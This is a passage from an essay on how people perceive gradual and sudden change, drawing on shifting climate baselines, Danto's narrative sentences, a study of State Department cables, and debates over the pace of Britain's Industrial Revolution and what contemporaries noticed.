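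If temperature rises by the same amount each year, the gap between today and a baseline that follows a few years behind stays constant, however much the total warming has grown. For example, if the baseline is the plain average of the levels two to eight years ago, the gap is always five years' worth of warming. Moore and colleagues applied their own, weighted baseline to 40 simulations of the American climate under high emissions. Although the country grew far hotter over the century, an average of 26 per cent of years were cooler than the moving baseline. The projection assumes that people will go on judging weather as they did in 2014–2016, and it covers only average temperatures. Moore and colleagues think that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to.

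The same baseline hides much less when growth is fast. Output that grows by 1 per cent a year, roughly the nineteenth-century rate for output per head, is about 5 per cent above its average of two to eight years before, and a bad harvest or a slump can easily mask that gap. A quantity that doubles every year is about 14 times its baseline. A shifting baseline is therefore a good reason to expect people to miss slow change, but a weak reason to expect them to miss a takeoff. The window of two to eight years comes from weather, however, and people may forget the past limits of computers faster or more slowly than they forget old winters.

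### Danto's ideal chronicler

People can tell whether winters have become warmer by comparing the present with the past, but it is harder to know which of today's events will turn out to matter. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in the 1960s that no amount of information about the present would be enough. He imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it all down. In 1618 the chronicler records that rebels in Prague have thrown some officials out of a window, but can't record that the Thirty Years War has begun, because nobody yet knows that a thirty-year war will follow. Similarly, the chronicler can record Isaac Newton's birth but not its importance.

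Danto called descriptions of this kind narrative sentences. They describe an event by referring to later ones, and historians use them constantly. Altman's statement in June 2025 that the takeoff had started is also a narrative sentence, because whether 2025 belongs to a takeoff depends on how far AI advances afterwards. Altman could predict, but not observe, that the takeoff had started, and he may have been right.

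Northcott (2026), in *What did Danto show?*, accepts the argument but thinks philosophers have made too much of it. He points out that it isn't special to human history, since a biologist who watches a population split in two can't know for many generations whether a new species has begun. He also separates it from cases where people miss the importance of what is in front of them because they lack the concept. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours in a Welsh valley looking for fossils and failed to notice the scored rocks and moraines that a glacier had left around them. Years later Darwin found the signs unmistakable. The evidence was already complete in 1831 and didn't depend on later events, but the two men did not think of glaciers.

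Northcott concludes that Danto's argument has little practical importance, because everyone already knows that some explanations have to wait. This seems right as far as certainty is concerned, but it leaves open how well people can guess an event's importance at the time. Some guesses have been excellent. Within days of the storming of the Bastille, people were treating it as a legitimate act of popular revolution, and the moon landing seemed historic at once and still does. But everyone remembers these examples, and the events that contemporaries wrongly called historic are much easier to forget. Judging how often people guess right requires a list of events that someone made before knowing which would matter.

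### Two million diplomatic cables

Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting history*, found something close to such a list in the archives of the US State Department. In 1973 the department began to keep electronic copies of its cables, the messages between Washington and its embassies. The researchers used 1,952,029 of them, from 1973 to 1979. Most deal with routine matters such as officials' travel plans. Decades later, the department's historians chose 1,723 of these cables, or 0.09 per cent, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official published record of American foreign policy. Risi and colleagues treated each cable as standing for an event, and counted the event as historically important if the cable was included in the published record.

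They also built a score for how important each cable had seemed at the time, using 22 labels that the diplomats had attached to their messages. The label "Cherokee", which marked a cable for the attention of the president or the secretary of state, raised the score, as did a "secret" classification. Labels for administrative business lowered it. Two historians who knew the period judged how much each label should count. The score is an indirect measure, because nobody had asked the diplomats what future historians would care about. A diplomat might have marked a cable secret and urgent because it named a source, without thinking it historic.

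The researchers then chose a cut-off and treated every cable above it as a prediction that historians would select it. Such predictions can go wrong by flagging a cable that historians ignored or by passing over one that they chose. Precision is the share of flagged cables that historians did choose. Recall is the share of the chosen cables that the score had flagged. Lowering the cut-off improves recall and usually harms precision. At the extreme, flagging everything gives perfect recall and almost no precision. The F1 score combines the two:

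F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high. Counting correct answers would not work, because someone who dismissed all two million cables as unimportant would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

The best F1 was 0.86 on a sample with one ordinary cable for each chosen one. It fell to 0.33 with 50 ordinary cables for each chosen one, to 0.24 with 100, and to 0.05 on the full set, where the ratio is 1,132 to one.

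The score fell because there were more ordinary cables that could be mistaken for important ones. The diplomats' judgment hadn't worsened, since their labels were the same in every sample. Even on the full set, the labels were informative. Flagging every cable would have scored 0.67 on the balanced sample and less than 0.002 on the full set, so the labels beat that strategy by a far wider margin on the full set. Of the ten cables with the highest scores, eight concerned events that still look important, such as the Iranian Revolution and the second treaty on limiting strategic arms. But people never encounter events in a balanced sample, so the score of 0.05 is closer to what a newspaper reader could expect.

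Danto's argument was about an observer with complete information, so Risi and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model that used thousands of features of each cable, including the topics of its text, rather than just the 22 labels. They trained it on cables from 1973–1978 to recognize the kinds that historians had chosen, then tested whether it could pick out the chosen cables from 1979. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the counts above them.

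| 1979 cables | Score from diplomats' labels | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 17 | 27 |
| False alarms | 753 | 173 |
| Chosen cables missed | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 2% | 14% |
| Recall | 10% | 16% |
| F1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The model's F1 score was about four times as high, mostly because it raised fewer false alarms. It still missed five out of six of the cables that historians chose. Only three of the cables it found were also among the 17 found using the diplomats' labels, so the two methods together found 41 of the 168, about a quarter.

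Some of the false alarms were not really mistakes, because an important negotiation produced many cables and the historians had room for only a few. Risi and colleagues found that 83 of the model's 173 false alarms dealt with the same subjects as its hits. Counting those as correct would raise F1 to 0.24 and precision to 55 per cent. The remaining weakness would then be the events the model missed. One example is a short, unclassified message, labelled administrative, in a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. The model gave it the second-lowest score of all the cables the historians chose. Scholars now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights. It became important partly because of later events and partly because historians now look for different things. The second reason is closer to Darwin's trouble in the Welsh valley than to the chronicler's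 in Prague.

Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct", but their evidence supports the more modest claim that picking out historic events is very hard when they are rare. Their model had an advantage nobody in 1979 could have had, because it learned from choices historians made decades later. But it represented the text of each cable crudely, as a mixture of up to 500 topics, each a list of words that tend to occur together. A current language model, which can analyze an argument, might do considerably better, so the 27 hits do not establish an upper limit on foresight.

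The official selection is also a proxy for historical importance. Its compilers can't have read all two million cables, and they were documenting foreign policy, so a historian of computing or of family life would have chosen others. If the compilers found their material partly by looking for secret and high-level cables, the diplomats' labels would seem to predict importance better than they did. Risi and colleagues leave open how far two historians would agree about which cables are historic. If historians working separately would choose largely different cables, no method could score well against any one selection, and part of the 0.05 would reflect disagreement about the past rather than ignorance of the future.

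### Seeing a trend and judging an event

The winters on the chart had already happened, so Liu's participants had everything they needed in front of them. Someone who underestimated the change could correct the mistake with a longer record, a fixed baseline, or perhaps a threshold such as the freezing of a lake. An embassy official in 1979 could not have corrected his mistakes this way, because a cable's importance depended partly on later events, which he could only forecast.

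A person can therefore do well at one task and badly at the other. An engineer who plots AI systems' scores every month may see the trend exactly and still have no idea which of the year's new systems historians will treat as the turning point. Someone else may recognise a historic announcement when it comes but be unaware of the trend that produced it.

The typical mistakes also differ. People paid too little attention to slow warming, while diplomats flagged too many cables, 770 in 1979 when historians chose only 168. Journalists and politicians seem to call too many events historic, too. In a simple web search, Risi and colleagues found more than a hundred uses of "historic moment" a month. Frequent talk of historic moments therefore doesn't show that people have noticed a gradual change, and they may learn to discount such talk before the change becomes large.

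The cables also help to explain why a period can seem clearer afterwards than it did to those living in it. The 1979 set contains about 880 cables a day, and historians chose roughly one every two days for the published volumes. Readers of those volumes don't see the other 321,486. Hindsight bias would make the chosen cables look more predictable than they were, and leaving out the rest would make them look easier to spot, even to a reader with no bias.

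These results apply less directly to the spread of a technology. A cable is written on a particular date, usually about something people did that week. Nobody sent a cable to report that factories were switching from one source of power to another, because the switch didn't happen in any single week. Such a change consists of thousands of small decisions, few of which would look important at the time or later. People who missed every one of those decisions could still have recognised the overall change if they had kept figures on it, or had returned to a town they had not seen for twenty years.

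## How fast Britain industrialised

Nobody measured Britain's total output while the country was industrialising. The first national census was in 1801, and censuses did not record occupations reasonably well until 1841, according to Harley in *Foundations of British Quantitative Economic History*. Economic historians have had to estimate growth from customs ledgers, tax records, parish registers and wages. Around 1960, many thought growth had risen sharply in the late eighteenth century. Since the 1980s, most have thought it rose slowly, and the standard estimate of output growth for 1801–1830 has dropped by 40 per cent.

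### The older picture of a sharp break

Mokyr's *Editor's Introduction* traces the usual dates of the Industrial Revolution, 1760 to 1830, to a 1948 book by T. S. Ashton. Ashton saw no revolution in technique, industry or social life in the sixty years before 1760. In 1960 the American economist Walt Rostow described a "take-off" in the late eighteenth century, when investment supposedly rose quickly and raised growth. Walther Hoffmann's index of industrial production seemed to fit this account, since its growth rose from 0.67 per cent a year in 1700–1760 to 2.45 per cent in 1760–1800.

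In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the first systematic estimates of British national income for the whole period. Their estimates only partly support the sharp break for which historians often cite them. They found that growth sped up in the 1740s and again in the 1780s and 1790s, but they found no break in the 1760s and 1770s, even though Richard Arkwright patented his water frame for spinning cotton and James Watt his improved steam engine in 1769. Their investment figures rose gradually over seven decades, which contradicted Rostow. Their estimates still showed an industrial revolution, though a little late, because growth was very fast after 1800.

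### What Crafts and Harley changed

In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley separately reworked these estimates. The table gives the growth rates Mokyr compiled, in per cent a year.

| Period | Income per head, Deane and Cole | Income per head, Crafts | Industrial output, Deane and Cole | Industrial output, Crafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 1760–1800 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.96 |
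| 1800–1830 | 1.61 | 0.52 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 1830–1870 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 2.9 | – |

Harley's own figures for industry are 1.6 per cent for 1770–1815 and 3.2 per cent for 1815–1841.

British income per head doubles between 1760 and 1830 at Deane and Cole's growth rates, but rises by only a quarter at Crafts's. If both series end at the same income in 1830, Crafts's rates imply that Britain was nearly 60 per cent richer in 1760 than Deane and Cole's do. The revision therefore changes the estimate of how rich Britain already was, as well as how fast it grew.

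Crafts's revision of Deane and Cole's estimates delayed the acceleration more than it flattened it. Growth per head roughly triples after 1800 in both series. After 1830, it nearly quadruples in Crafts's series but rises only modestly in Deane and Cole's.

Much of the difference comes from the weight given to cotton. Industrial growth is the average growth of separate industries, weighted by their size. Between 1760 and 1800 cotton output grew by 7.57 per cent a year and linen by 1.44 per cent, so moving ten percentage points of weight from linen to cotton raises the overall growth rate by about 0.6 points. Hoffmann had no data for many industries. Harley (2013), in *British and European Industrialization*, explains that Hoffmann's method implicitly gave these industries cotton's exceptional growth. Together they were about as large as cotton, so in effect he counted cotton twice.

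Deane and Cole's index had a different problem. They estimated the output of manufactures that Britain traded abroad from the combined volume of imports and exports. For farming and services, which made up nearly three-quarters of the index in 1700, they relied mainly on population. Harley points out that the acceleration they found in the 1740s therefore simply reflects faster population growth, and the one in the 1780s faster growth in trade. The index also conflicted with their own chapters on particular industries, where textile output rose by only a third between 1770 and 1800, while their index of manufacturing more than doubled.

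The problem with Deane and Cole's estimates for the early nineteenth century was the price index they used to convert income in the money of the day into real output. If such an index falls further than prices actually did, it overstates output growth. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, reports that Stephen Broadberry and colleagues have since built estimates from the output side and broadly confirmed the downward revision. Crafts also compares growth accounts from the early 1980s, which relied on Deane and Cole, with modern ones. For 1801–1830, the estimate of output growth falls from 2.7 to 1.62 per cent a year. The estimate of growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, falls from 1.3 to 0.19 per cent.

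In 1994 Javier Cuenca challenged the revision, arguing that cotton prices had fallen faster after 1770 than Crafts and Harley assumed, so the same revenue represented more cloth. He put industrial growth at 2.61 per cent a year to 1801, against 1.27 per cent in their 1992 estimate. They replied that his prices would make cotton a far larger industry in 1770 than anyone had supposed. Mokyr reckoned that Cuenca's figures would raise growth in national output between 1760 and 1801 only from about 1 to about 1.4 per cent a year. But population grew by about 40 per cent in those years, so output per head would have risen by about 25 per cent instead of 6. Crafts's figure of 0.17 per cent is therefore not settled, because it depends heavily on disputed eighteenth-century cotton prices.

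### How a sudden change disappears into a total

Slow national growth is compatible with a sudden change in one industry. Suppose that a whole economy grows by 0.8 per cent a year until an invention raises growth to 6 per cent in a sector with 5 per cent of output. Growth of the total is the average of the two rates, weighted by their shares:

total growth = 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1.06 per cent

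The sector's growth rate has risen more than sevenfold, but total growth has risen by about a quarter of a percentage point. If the sector and the rest of the economy keep growing at their current rates, the sector's share of the economy will increase, and so will total growth.

| Years after the invention | Sector's share of output | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 8% | 1.2% |
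| 20 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 19% | 1.8% |
| 40 | 28% | 2.3% |

The growth rate of the total rises by only about 0.03 percentage points a year. A historian who saw only the last column would see growth accelerate smoothly over forty years and might reasonably conclude that nothing abrupt had happened.

The example holds prices constant, but by the early nineteenth century the price of coarse cotton yarn had fallen to about a third of its mid-eighteenth-century level. When an industry's prices fall this far, its share of the economy's income grows less than its physical output would suggest. How much this slows overall growth depends on which prices the historian uses as weights, which is one reason the estimates are hard to settle.

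Growth rates in British industries diverged after 1760. Growth in cotton output rose from 1.37 per cent a year in 1700–1760 to 7.57 per cent in 1760–1800, which cut its doubling time from about 51 years to under ten. Over the same periods, growth in iron rose from 0.60 to 4.10 per cent, while linen rose only from 1.25 to 1.44 per cent and leather from 0.25 to 0.57. These figures come from Crafts, the historian best known for arguing that growth was gradual.

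Steam took even longer to affect overall productivity growth. It was a general-purpose technology, used across much of the economy and improved over many decades. But Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, estimates that it added less than 0.01 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 1760 and 1830. Even between 1830 and 1860, with the railways, it added only 0.24 points a year. Britain had about 35,000 steam horsepower in 1800, 160,000 in 1830 and 1.7 million in 1870. For a long time water power was cheaper for most users, and farming and most services hardly used steam at all.

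Mokyr goes further, writing that two-sector models make abrupt changes in the whole economy mathematically impossible. That is true at growth rates like cotton's, but not in general. In the model of AI output tripling every year, total growth rose from 2.4 to 100 per cent in four years, even though AI, like cotton, started as a tiny share of output. A sector's growth has little effect on the total until the sector makes up a substantial share of output, which takes decades at 6 per cent a year.

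### What national totals leave out

Berg and Hudson made the fullest case against the revision in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1990; published as a journal article in 1992). They thought Crafts had looked for the Industrial Revolution in the wrong place, and noted that people at the time wrote of enormous change.

Slow national growth could hide rapid regional change, as it did in woollen cloth. Britain's output rose by 150 per cent over the eighteenth century, an average of less than 1 per cent a year, while Yorkshire's share of it rose from about 20 to about 60 per cent. If national output at the start of the century is set at 100, Yorkshire's output grew from about 20 to 150, or seven and a half times its earlier level, while output everywhere else grew by only a quarter, from 80 to 100. To gain that share, Yorkshire's clothiers had to change how they borrowed, sold and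 organised their work, as well as what kinds of cloth they made.

Berg and Hudson also object to dividing the economy into a modern sector and a traditional one. Cotton manufacturers ran steam-powered spinning mills and also employed hand weavers who worked at home, often for decades after power looms were available. Woollen artisans in West Yorkshire jointly built mills for some of their processes. In 1788 Peter Stubs of Warrington was an innkeeper, brewer and file-maker, and used the dregs of his beer barrels to strengthen the files. Such overlap makes it hard to say what share of output the "modern" sector had, but a sudden change in one sector would still be diluted in the average, even in an economy with twenty overlapping sectors.

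Other changes do not appear in output figures. Employers brought women and children into manufacturing on an unusual scale and tried out new kinds of work discipline on them. The first spinning jennies had a horizontal wheel that suited the posture of children aged nine to twelve. Someone who sent a child to work on such a machine had experienced a large change, regardless of how much national income grew that year.

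Much of Berg and Hudson's criticism concerns the data. Crafts's estimates of how many people worked in each trade rest largely on burial records, which contain little about women's and children's jobs. The scholar who helped compile the estimates warned that the numbers for broad groups could be wrong by as much as 60 per cent. Crafts's sample of industries omitted chemicals, engineering and many metal goods. He also assumed that services grew in line with population before 1801. Berg and Hudson think that such gaps lead to underestimates of growth more often than overestimates, because small new firms leave few records. That is plausible, but they offer no overall estimate of their own, so the size of the bias remains unknown.

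Crafts tested industrial output in seven European countries for a lasting rise in trend growth and found one only in Britain and Hungary. By that test Germany and Russia had no industrial revolution, so either the figures are poor or a break in the national trend is a bad way to identify an industrial revolution.

Crafts and Harley replied in 1992 that they had never denied a profound transformation. They wrote that innovation in industry "did create a genuine Industrial Revolution" in Britain's economic and social structure, but affected growth less than people had believed. They thus conceded most of what Berg and Hudson say about regions and work, but kept their estimates of growth. In 2014 Crafts also accepted that Britain had been more industrial in the mid-eighteenth century than his earlier work assumed. Productivity per industrial worker must therefore have grown faster than historians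 of the 1980s thought, though more slowly than earlier writers claimed.

Peter Temin raised a different objection in 1997. If only a few industries such as cotton and iron were advancing, Britain should have exported their products and imported most other manufactures. But it kept exporting linen, glass, beer, buttons, soap and candles. Crafts and Harley responded by simulating an economy in which a fast-growing population and limited farmland forced Britain to pay for imported food with exports of all kinds. The simulation shows only that slow progress in the older industries could have produced these exports.

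### When sustained growth began

If Britain was already fairly rich in 1760, it must have grown earlier. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) made the most recent major attempt to date the start of that growth. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, they estimate productivity in England from 1250 to 1870. They rely mostly on wages and population, which are among the best-recorded series over that period, and avoid national output figures for the early centuries.

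In a farming economy with a fixed amount of land, more workers means less land for each, so wages fall. Bouscasse and colleagues' simplest version of this is

*w* = constant + *a* − α*l*

where *w*, *a* and *l* are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and the number of workers, and α measures how strongly extra workers push wages down. They estimated α partly from the Black Death, which killed so many people that wages rose steeply. With α known, any change in wages that population cannot explain counts as a change in productivity. For example, if α were one half and population doubled with no fall in wages, productivity would have risen by about 41 per cent.

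In 1630 England had almost exactly the same population and real wages as in 1300, which suggests that productivity had not changed in more than three centuries. After that, population and wages rose together. In the full model, productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2 per cent per decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 per cent per decade from 1810 to 1860. At 2 per cent per decade, productivity takes 350 years to double, which is too slow for anyone living through it to have noticed.

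The start of growth in 1600 is more secure than the size of the later acceleration. The March 2021 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), had growth of 4 per cent per decade from 1600 to 1810 and then "a rapid acceleration". Another draft of *When Did Growth Begin?* had 3 per cent until 1760 and 6 per cent from 1770. All three versions begin growth in 1600. The break around 1810 depends heavily on how the model treats land, which mattered less once coal replaced wood and muscle as the main source of energy. If Bouscasse and colleagues ignore that shift, they find a much larger jump in productivity in 1810. They are probably right to include it, but the part of the jump they reclassify as a change in the structure of the economy still happened.

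Most other researchers agree that growth began before the famous inventions, but they disagree about when. Broadberry and colleagues find slow growth in output per head from 1270. Patrick Wallis and others find that the share of workers in farming began its long fall around 1600. The main dissenter is Gregory Clark, whose series puts English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, though he called the swings in this series inexplicable unless they were measurement errors.

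Recent research has therefore moved the start of growth earlier by well over a century, while the revised national accounts have moved the main acceleration later. In Crafts's 2019 figures, output per hour worked grew by 0.29 per cent a year in 1800–1830, 1.11 per cent in 1830–1856 and 2.06 per cent in 1856–1873. The growth rate rose about sevenfold within a long lifetime, mostly after Ashton's revolution ends. Crafts (2021) still calls this a gradual acceleration and not a take-off in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*. That is fair for any one decade, but a grandparent and grandchild would have lived in economies growing at very different rates.

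### Historians and the economies they lived in

Cannadine (1984), in *The present and the past in the English industrial revolution 1880-1980*, argued that each generation of historians had seen its own economic worries in the Industrial Revolution. Until the 1920s, while social surveys were exposing urban poverty, historians wrote about the hardship it caused. His account, as summarised in *State versus Market in the early historiography of the Industrial Revolution*, traces this stress on "terrible social results" to the late Victorian debate over the condition of England. From the mid-1920s to the early 1950s, after war and slump, historians stressed the cycles of boom and depression through which Britain had industrialised. During the long post-war boom, when Rostow wrote his book, they treated the Industrial Revolution as the first case of economic growth, with lessons for poor countries.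 After the boom ended in the early 1970s, they came to see the Industrial Revolution as limited and slow.

In an earlier review for the London Review of Books, Cannadine had teased the new quantitative historians, writing that it was "especially comforting in these days of rapid de-industrialisation" to learn that the Industrial Revolution had hardly happened by 1860.

The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only four periods, and someone who already knows both the economy and the books of each can match them up too easily. The 1980s fit badly, because the decline of British industry supported two contrary accounts of the Industrial Revolution. *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution* (Coleman, 1989) describes how, as mills and shipyards closed, the public flocked to industrial museums and Margaret Thatcher's governments celebrated the period as a triumph of enterprise. Meanwhile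 economic historians, whose method Coleman disliked, were trying in his words to "squash the Revolution into evolution".

Even if Cannadine is right about why historians changed their minds, Crafts and Harley could still be right about growth. Hoffmann did give cotton too much weight, and anyone can verify that regardless of how the economy was doing in 1982. The estimates have also outlasted the mood that supposedly produced them. British labour productivity grew by a healthy 2.08 per cent a year from 1995 to 2007, yet the people who calculate growth rates did not return to the view that the Industrial Revolution was fast.

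The influence of the present is easier to see in the questions historians ask. Crafts compared steam with information technology in 2002, just after the dot-com boom. Bouscasse and colleagues relate their findings on stagnant wages to current worries about automation and AI. The practice of measuring the Industrial Revolution by national output per head also reflected the concerns of its time. It came from the growth economics of the 1950s, and both Rostow and those who refuted him accepted it.

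The claim that the revolution was "really" gradual is well supported for national output per head before 1830, but much less so for the period as a whole. Cotton output, Yorkshire's wool trade and the number of patents, which turned sharply upwards in the late 1750s, are just as real and changed much faster. Hartwell (1990), in *Was There an Industrial Revolution?*, called the question absurd because anyone can see the difference between a factory and a farm, but that difference doesn't show how quickly the change happened. Jonathan Hughes had objected in 1970 that nothing that takes seventy years can be abrupt, since those years "passed no more rapidly" for the British than the last seventy had for his readers. Mokyr answers that the seventy years after 1760 brought far more change than the seventy before. Both can be right, because Hughes was judging the pace against a human life and Mokyr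 against the previous trend.

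## What witnesses of Britain's industrialisation noticed

One common dating of the Industrial Revolution, longer than Ashton's, runs from about 1763 to 1846. A person who was twenty at the start would have been 103 at the end, so almost every witness saw only part of it, and none of them had growth estimates. They left diaries, speeches, pamphlets, travel books and memoirs, and historians have read these in two ways. Riello and O'Brien (2004), in *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution*, conclude that most Britons seemed unaware of living through a transition to a modern world, and that a sense of irreversible change spread only slowly before the middle of the nineteenth century. Corfield (2014), in *Britain's Political, Cultural & Industrial Revolutions*, collects statements from 1711 onwards by people who thought the country was changing enormously.

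Both views can be right because they apply different tests. Riello and O'Brien ask whether people understood that Britain was going through a revolution that mattered for the history of civilisation, a test few people in any period would pass. Corfield asks only whether they remarked on large changes. A weaver could see new mills without connecting them with the new canals, and a member of Parliament who did connect them might still not expect growth to last.

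### The Britons who seemed not to notice

According to Riello and O'Brien, those unaware of industrialisation included most of the aristocracy and the governing class, the economists Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, and the writers Austen, Burke, Byron, Coleridge, Keats, Shelley and Wordsworth. They attribute this partly to geography. The ruling class lived in the countryside and spent the social season in London or Bath, and much of the South, East Anglia, Wales, Scotland and Ireland looked as it always had. Politicians knew something about industry but paid more attention to overseas trade figures.

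The famous names are weaker evidence than they seem, because seven of the ten had died by the end of 1824, before the first railway between cities and before most of the acceleration in Crafts's estimates. Byron's first speech in the House of Lords, in 1812, opposed a bill to hang workers who broke machines. A character in Wordsworth's poem *The Excursion* (1814) says he has lived to see "a new and unforeseen creation" rise from the country's industry.

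Ordinary diaries are a better test of what people noticed, and Riello and O'Brien report that only a few diaries from the time seem to discuss industrialisation at all. But a diary, like a diplomatic cable, mostly records the day's events, so someone who wrote about the weather and the price of bread for forty years may still have known that the town had tripled in size.

People could also be badly wrong about a large change that nobody had measured. Before the first census in 1801, a sizeable minority of educated people thought the population was stagnant or even shrinking, when it had grown considerably. People could see crowded streets in Manchester but not the size of the national population, and someone who judged by local impressions in a quiet county would have had no reason to suspect it was growing.

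Riello and O'Brien also describe a great deal of worried writing about machinery, factories and towns from the 1820s to the 1840s, so they think Britons did notice change. In their view, though, educated residents reacted to parts of the process and "lacked a nationwide view, historical perspective and foresight".

### What visitors from abroad saw

Riello and O'Brien turned to foreigners to find people who saw more. They examined about 90 diaries and travelogues and used about 70, mostly written between the end of the Napoleonic Wars and the Great Exhibition of 1851. The writers came from the United States and much of western Europe. Riello and O'Brien say the sample is not representative, which is hard to avoid with travellers who could afford the trip and wanted to write about it.

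Britain's factories astonished many foreign visitors. One, named Escher, thought the chimneys looked so much like obelisks that he might have arrived in Egypt. Alexis de Tocqueville, approaching Manchester, saw thirty or forty factories towering over the hills. The French socialist Flora Tristan wrote that a steam engine of 500 horsepower filled the soul with terror. Visitors compared the mills with what they had at home, while residents compared them with last year's mills, so chimneys that amazed visitors could seem ordinary to residents.

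Several American visitors were not astonished at all, which makes this explanation more convincing. Orville Dewey found the famous railway at Liverpool "not impressive at all". Nathaniel Carter thought a Manchester cotton mill far inferior to some American ones, and the Boston lawyer Elias Derby noticed English workers doing by hand what New England did by machine. National pride surely played a part, but people who already had modern mills at home would also find less that was new in Lancashire. Foreigners who came in the eighteenth century also commented on British industry without any clear sense that the country was exceptional. Foreign visitors were astonished only when British industry differed greatly from what they knew at home.

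Visitors' accounts are also selective, because visitors recorded what was unusual and left out what Britain shared with the rest of Europe. Few remarked, as the German travel writer Johann Georg Kohl did in Leeds in the early 1840s, on how many small clothiers still worked at home. Travel books had followed a set pattern since the 1720s, and writers borrowed each other's images of hellfire and the forges of Vulcan. Some saw what they had read about, like the American MacLellan, who was comforted to find British workmen as slothful as he had been led to expect. Factory owners who feared industrial spies also kept many visitors out, and a Birmingham gunmaker turned away the King of Saxony.

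Even an honest and observant traveller could say little about the speed of change after a single visit. He could see how different Manchester was from Paris, but not how long it had taken to become so. Unlike most visitors, the Swiss steelmaker Johann Conrad Fischer could compare what he saw across decades, because he visited Britain several times between 1814 and 1851. On his last visit he found Boulton and Watt's Soho works, once the most advanced engine factory in the world, in a decrepit state, and he was struck by how soon it had grown old.

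### A century of "revolutions"

Some Britons also judged change over a long period. The table lists statements of great change from Corfield's collection and the one in Hardy's *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution* (2016).

| Year | Who | What had changed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1728 | Daniel Defoe | Trade, and how the poor earned a living | The sixteenth century |
| 1754 | *Gentleman's Magazine* | England as a whole | Thirty years earlier |
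| 1767 | Report on roads and canals | Transport | Recent years |
| 1789 | William Combe | Cotton spinning | The time before Arkwright's machine |
| 1807 | Robert Southey | Nearly everything | 1760 |
| 1814 | Patrick Colquhoun | Manufactures | Thirty years earlier |
| 1822 | Lord Liverpool | "The whole face of the country" | 1792 |
| 1824 | William Huskisson | Cotton exports | 1780 |

Most of these witnesses compared the present with a time decades earlier, and several invented a traveller to make the comparison. The writer in the *Gentleman's Magazine* imagined someone repeating a tour of England after thirty years and finding "a land of enchantment". Liverpool, then Prime Minister, imagined a man who had been abroad since before 1792. Southey, a poet and essayist, published his *Letters from England* as the work of a Spanish visitor. Corfield explains that this familiar literary device let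 an author point out developments that readers would otherwise take for granted.

Southey's Spaniard doubts that any kingdom had ever changed so much in so few years without a violent upheaval. By his account, London had doubled in size, taxes had risen fivefold, canals crossed the island, travel was far quicker, and the manufacturing system had gone as far as it could. Britain had also lost an empire in America and gained one in the East. He calls the steam engine "almost as great an epocha as the invention of printing". That was an impressive judgment for 1807, since Crafts estimates that steam hardly affected productivity before 1830. Southey was right about steam, but it was one item on a long list that also included the falling value of money and changes in dress. The list left out smallpox vaccination, rapid population growth, the spread of literacy and the early experiments with electricity.

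Several of these writers used the word "revolution", but Corfield argues that they usually didn't mean that the change was sudden. In politics the word had come to mean the overthrow of a ruler, as in 1688, but in writing about society and trade it meant a large change, even one produced by many small, gradual steps. The essayist Joseph Addison reported "a very great revolution" in manners in 1711, and another writer found "very extraordinary revolutions" in dress in 1754. The 1767 report's claim that there had never been "a more astonishing Revolution" than in England's transport referred to the accumulated work of many turnpike trusts and canal builders.

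This holds for much of the eighteenth century but less well afterwards. Southey's 1807 passage stresses speed without using the word. In 1812 he went further and argued that there had been a break in the trend. In an article that Hardy quotes, he claimed that the character of the lower orders had hardly changed between the Reformation and about 1770, and that a "tremendous change" had then begun, chiefly because of machinery. Colquhoun, a merchant and statistician who had studied the cotton industry since the 1780s, wrote in 1814 that the speed of progress in manufacturing "exceeds all credibility". By then some well-informed people did think that change had become sudden, though they meant sudden over thirty or forty years.

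Such statements are a poor guide to when growth sped up. On Crafts's figures, income per head rose by only about 9 per cent in the thirty years before the *Gentleman's Magazine* described England as being as different from its former self as Borneo or Madagascar. People made much the same claim in 1754, 1807 and 1822, when growth rates were very different. Writers announced astonishing change in every generation, so they were bound to be right eventually, like the diplomats who marked too many cables as important. Corfield was also looking for such statements, so her collection can't show what share of the population agreed with them.

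They also had good reason to doubt that the change would last. Hardy describes how, during the wars with France from 1793 to 1815, people feared that the fighting would hinder or distort trade. When peace brought a slump, the success of British manufacturing looked as if it might have been an artificial product of the war. People could not look back over fifty years and conclude that the transformation was permanent until after the recovery of the early 1820s. In 1824, 55 years after James Watt patented his engine, Liverpool and Huskisson backed a campaign to put a statue of him in Westminster Abbey, an unprecedented honour for an inventor.

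### Why the economists expected growth to stop

The economists' failure to notice seems the hardest to excuse, since their job was to understand the economy. Wrigley's *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* says that a man in the street in the 1790s would have been astonished to learn that he was living through a revolution more important than the French one. In Wrigley's view, Smith, Malthus and Ricardo were just as unaware, and they also had an argument for why no such revolution could happen.

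The argument that growth would stop was a good one. Production needs labour, capital and land. Labour and capital can grow, but the supply of land is fixed, and almost everything came from it: food, wool, leather, timber, and the wood and charcoal that people burned to smelt metal. To produce more, a country had to farm worse land or work its existing land harder. Either way, each extra worker and each extra pound of capital would eventually yield less, until growth stopped. Better techniques could delay this but not prevent it for ever. Ricardo thought "the laws of nature" made the limit permanent, and past experience supported him, since earlier bursts of growth had always faded.

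Coal broke the link between energy and land, because it came from forests that had grown millions of years before. The table uses Wrigley's estimates for England and Wales, from an article for VoxEU. The shares are calculated from the other two columns.

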